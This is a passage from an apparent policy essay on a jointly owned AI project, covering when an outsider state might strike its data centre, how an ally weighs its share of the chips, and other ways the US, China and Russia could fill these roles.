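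Timing would add to the pressure. Once both owners have copies of the finished weights, bombing the data centre no longer destroys the model, and a strike might remove only 20% of the loss instead of 70%. An outsider planning to attack would therefore want to do so before training ended, just as Israel wanted to hit Osirak before the reactor started up. Announcing a completion date would give the outsider a deadline for attacking, even though such openness might seem reassuring.

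The ally worries instead that the host will shut it out. Having its own copy of the weights helps, but the ally also needs chips to run the model. If nine tenths of the project's chips are in the host's territory, the ally could run only a ninth as many copies of the model as the host after a quarrel. It would be safer with half the chips on its own soil. A second site would also make the project harder to destroy, but the owners would have to guard both sites against theft.

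In Belfield's plan the host is the United States and the outsider is China, but the three roles could be divided differently. If the United States and China owned a project together, each would have people inside the other's most worrying programme, which is the nearest AI equivalent to Israel and Iran sharing an enrichment plant. Russia might then be the outsider. It has a large nuclear arsenal but little AI of its own, and it would face the two strongest AI powers together.
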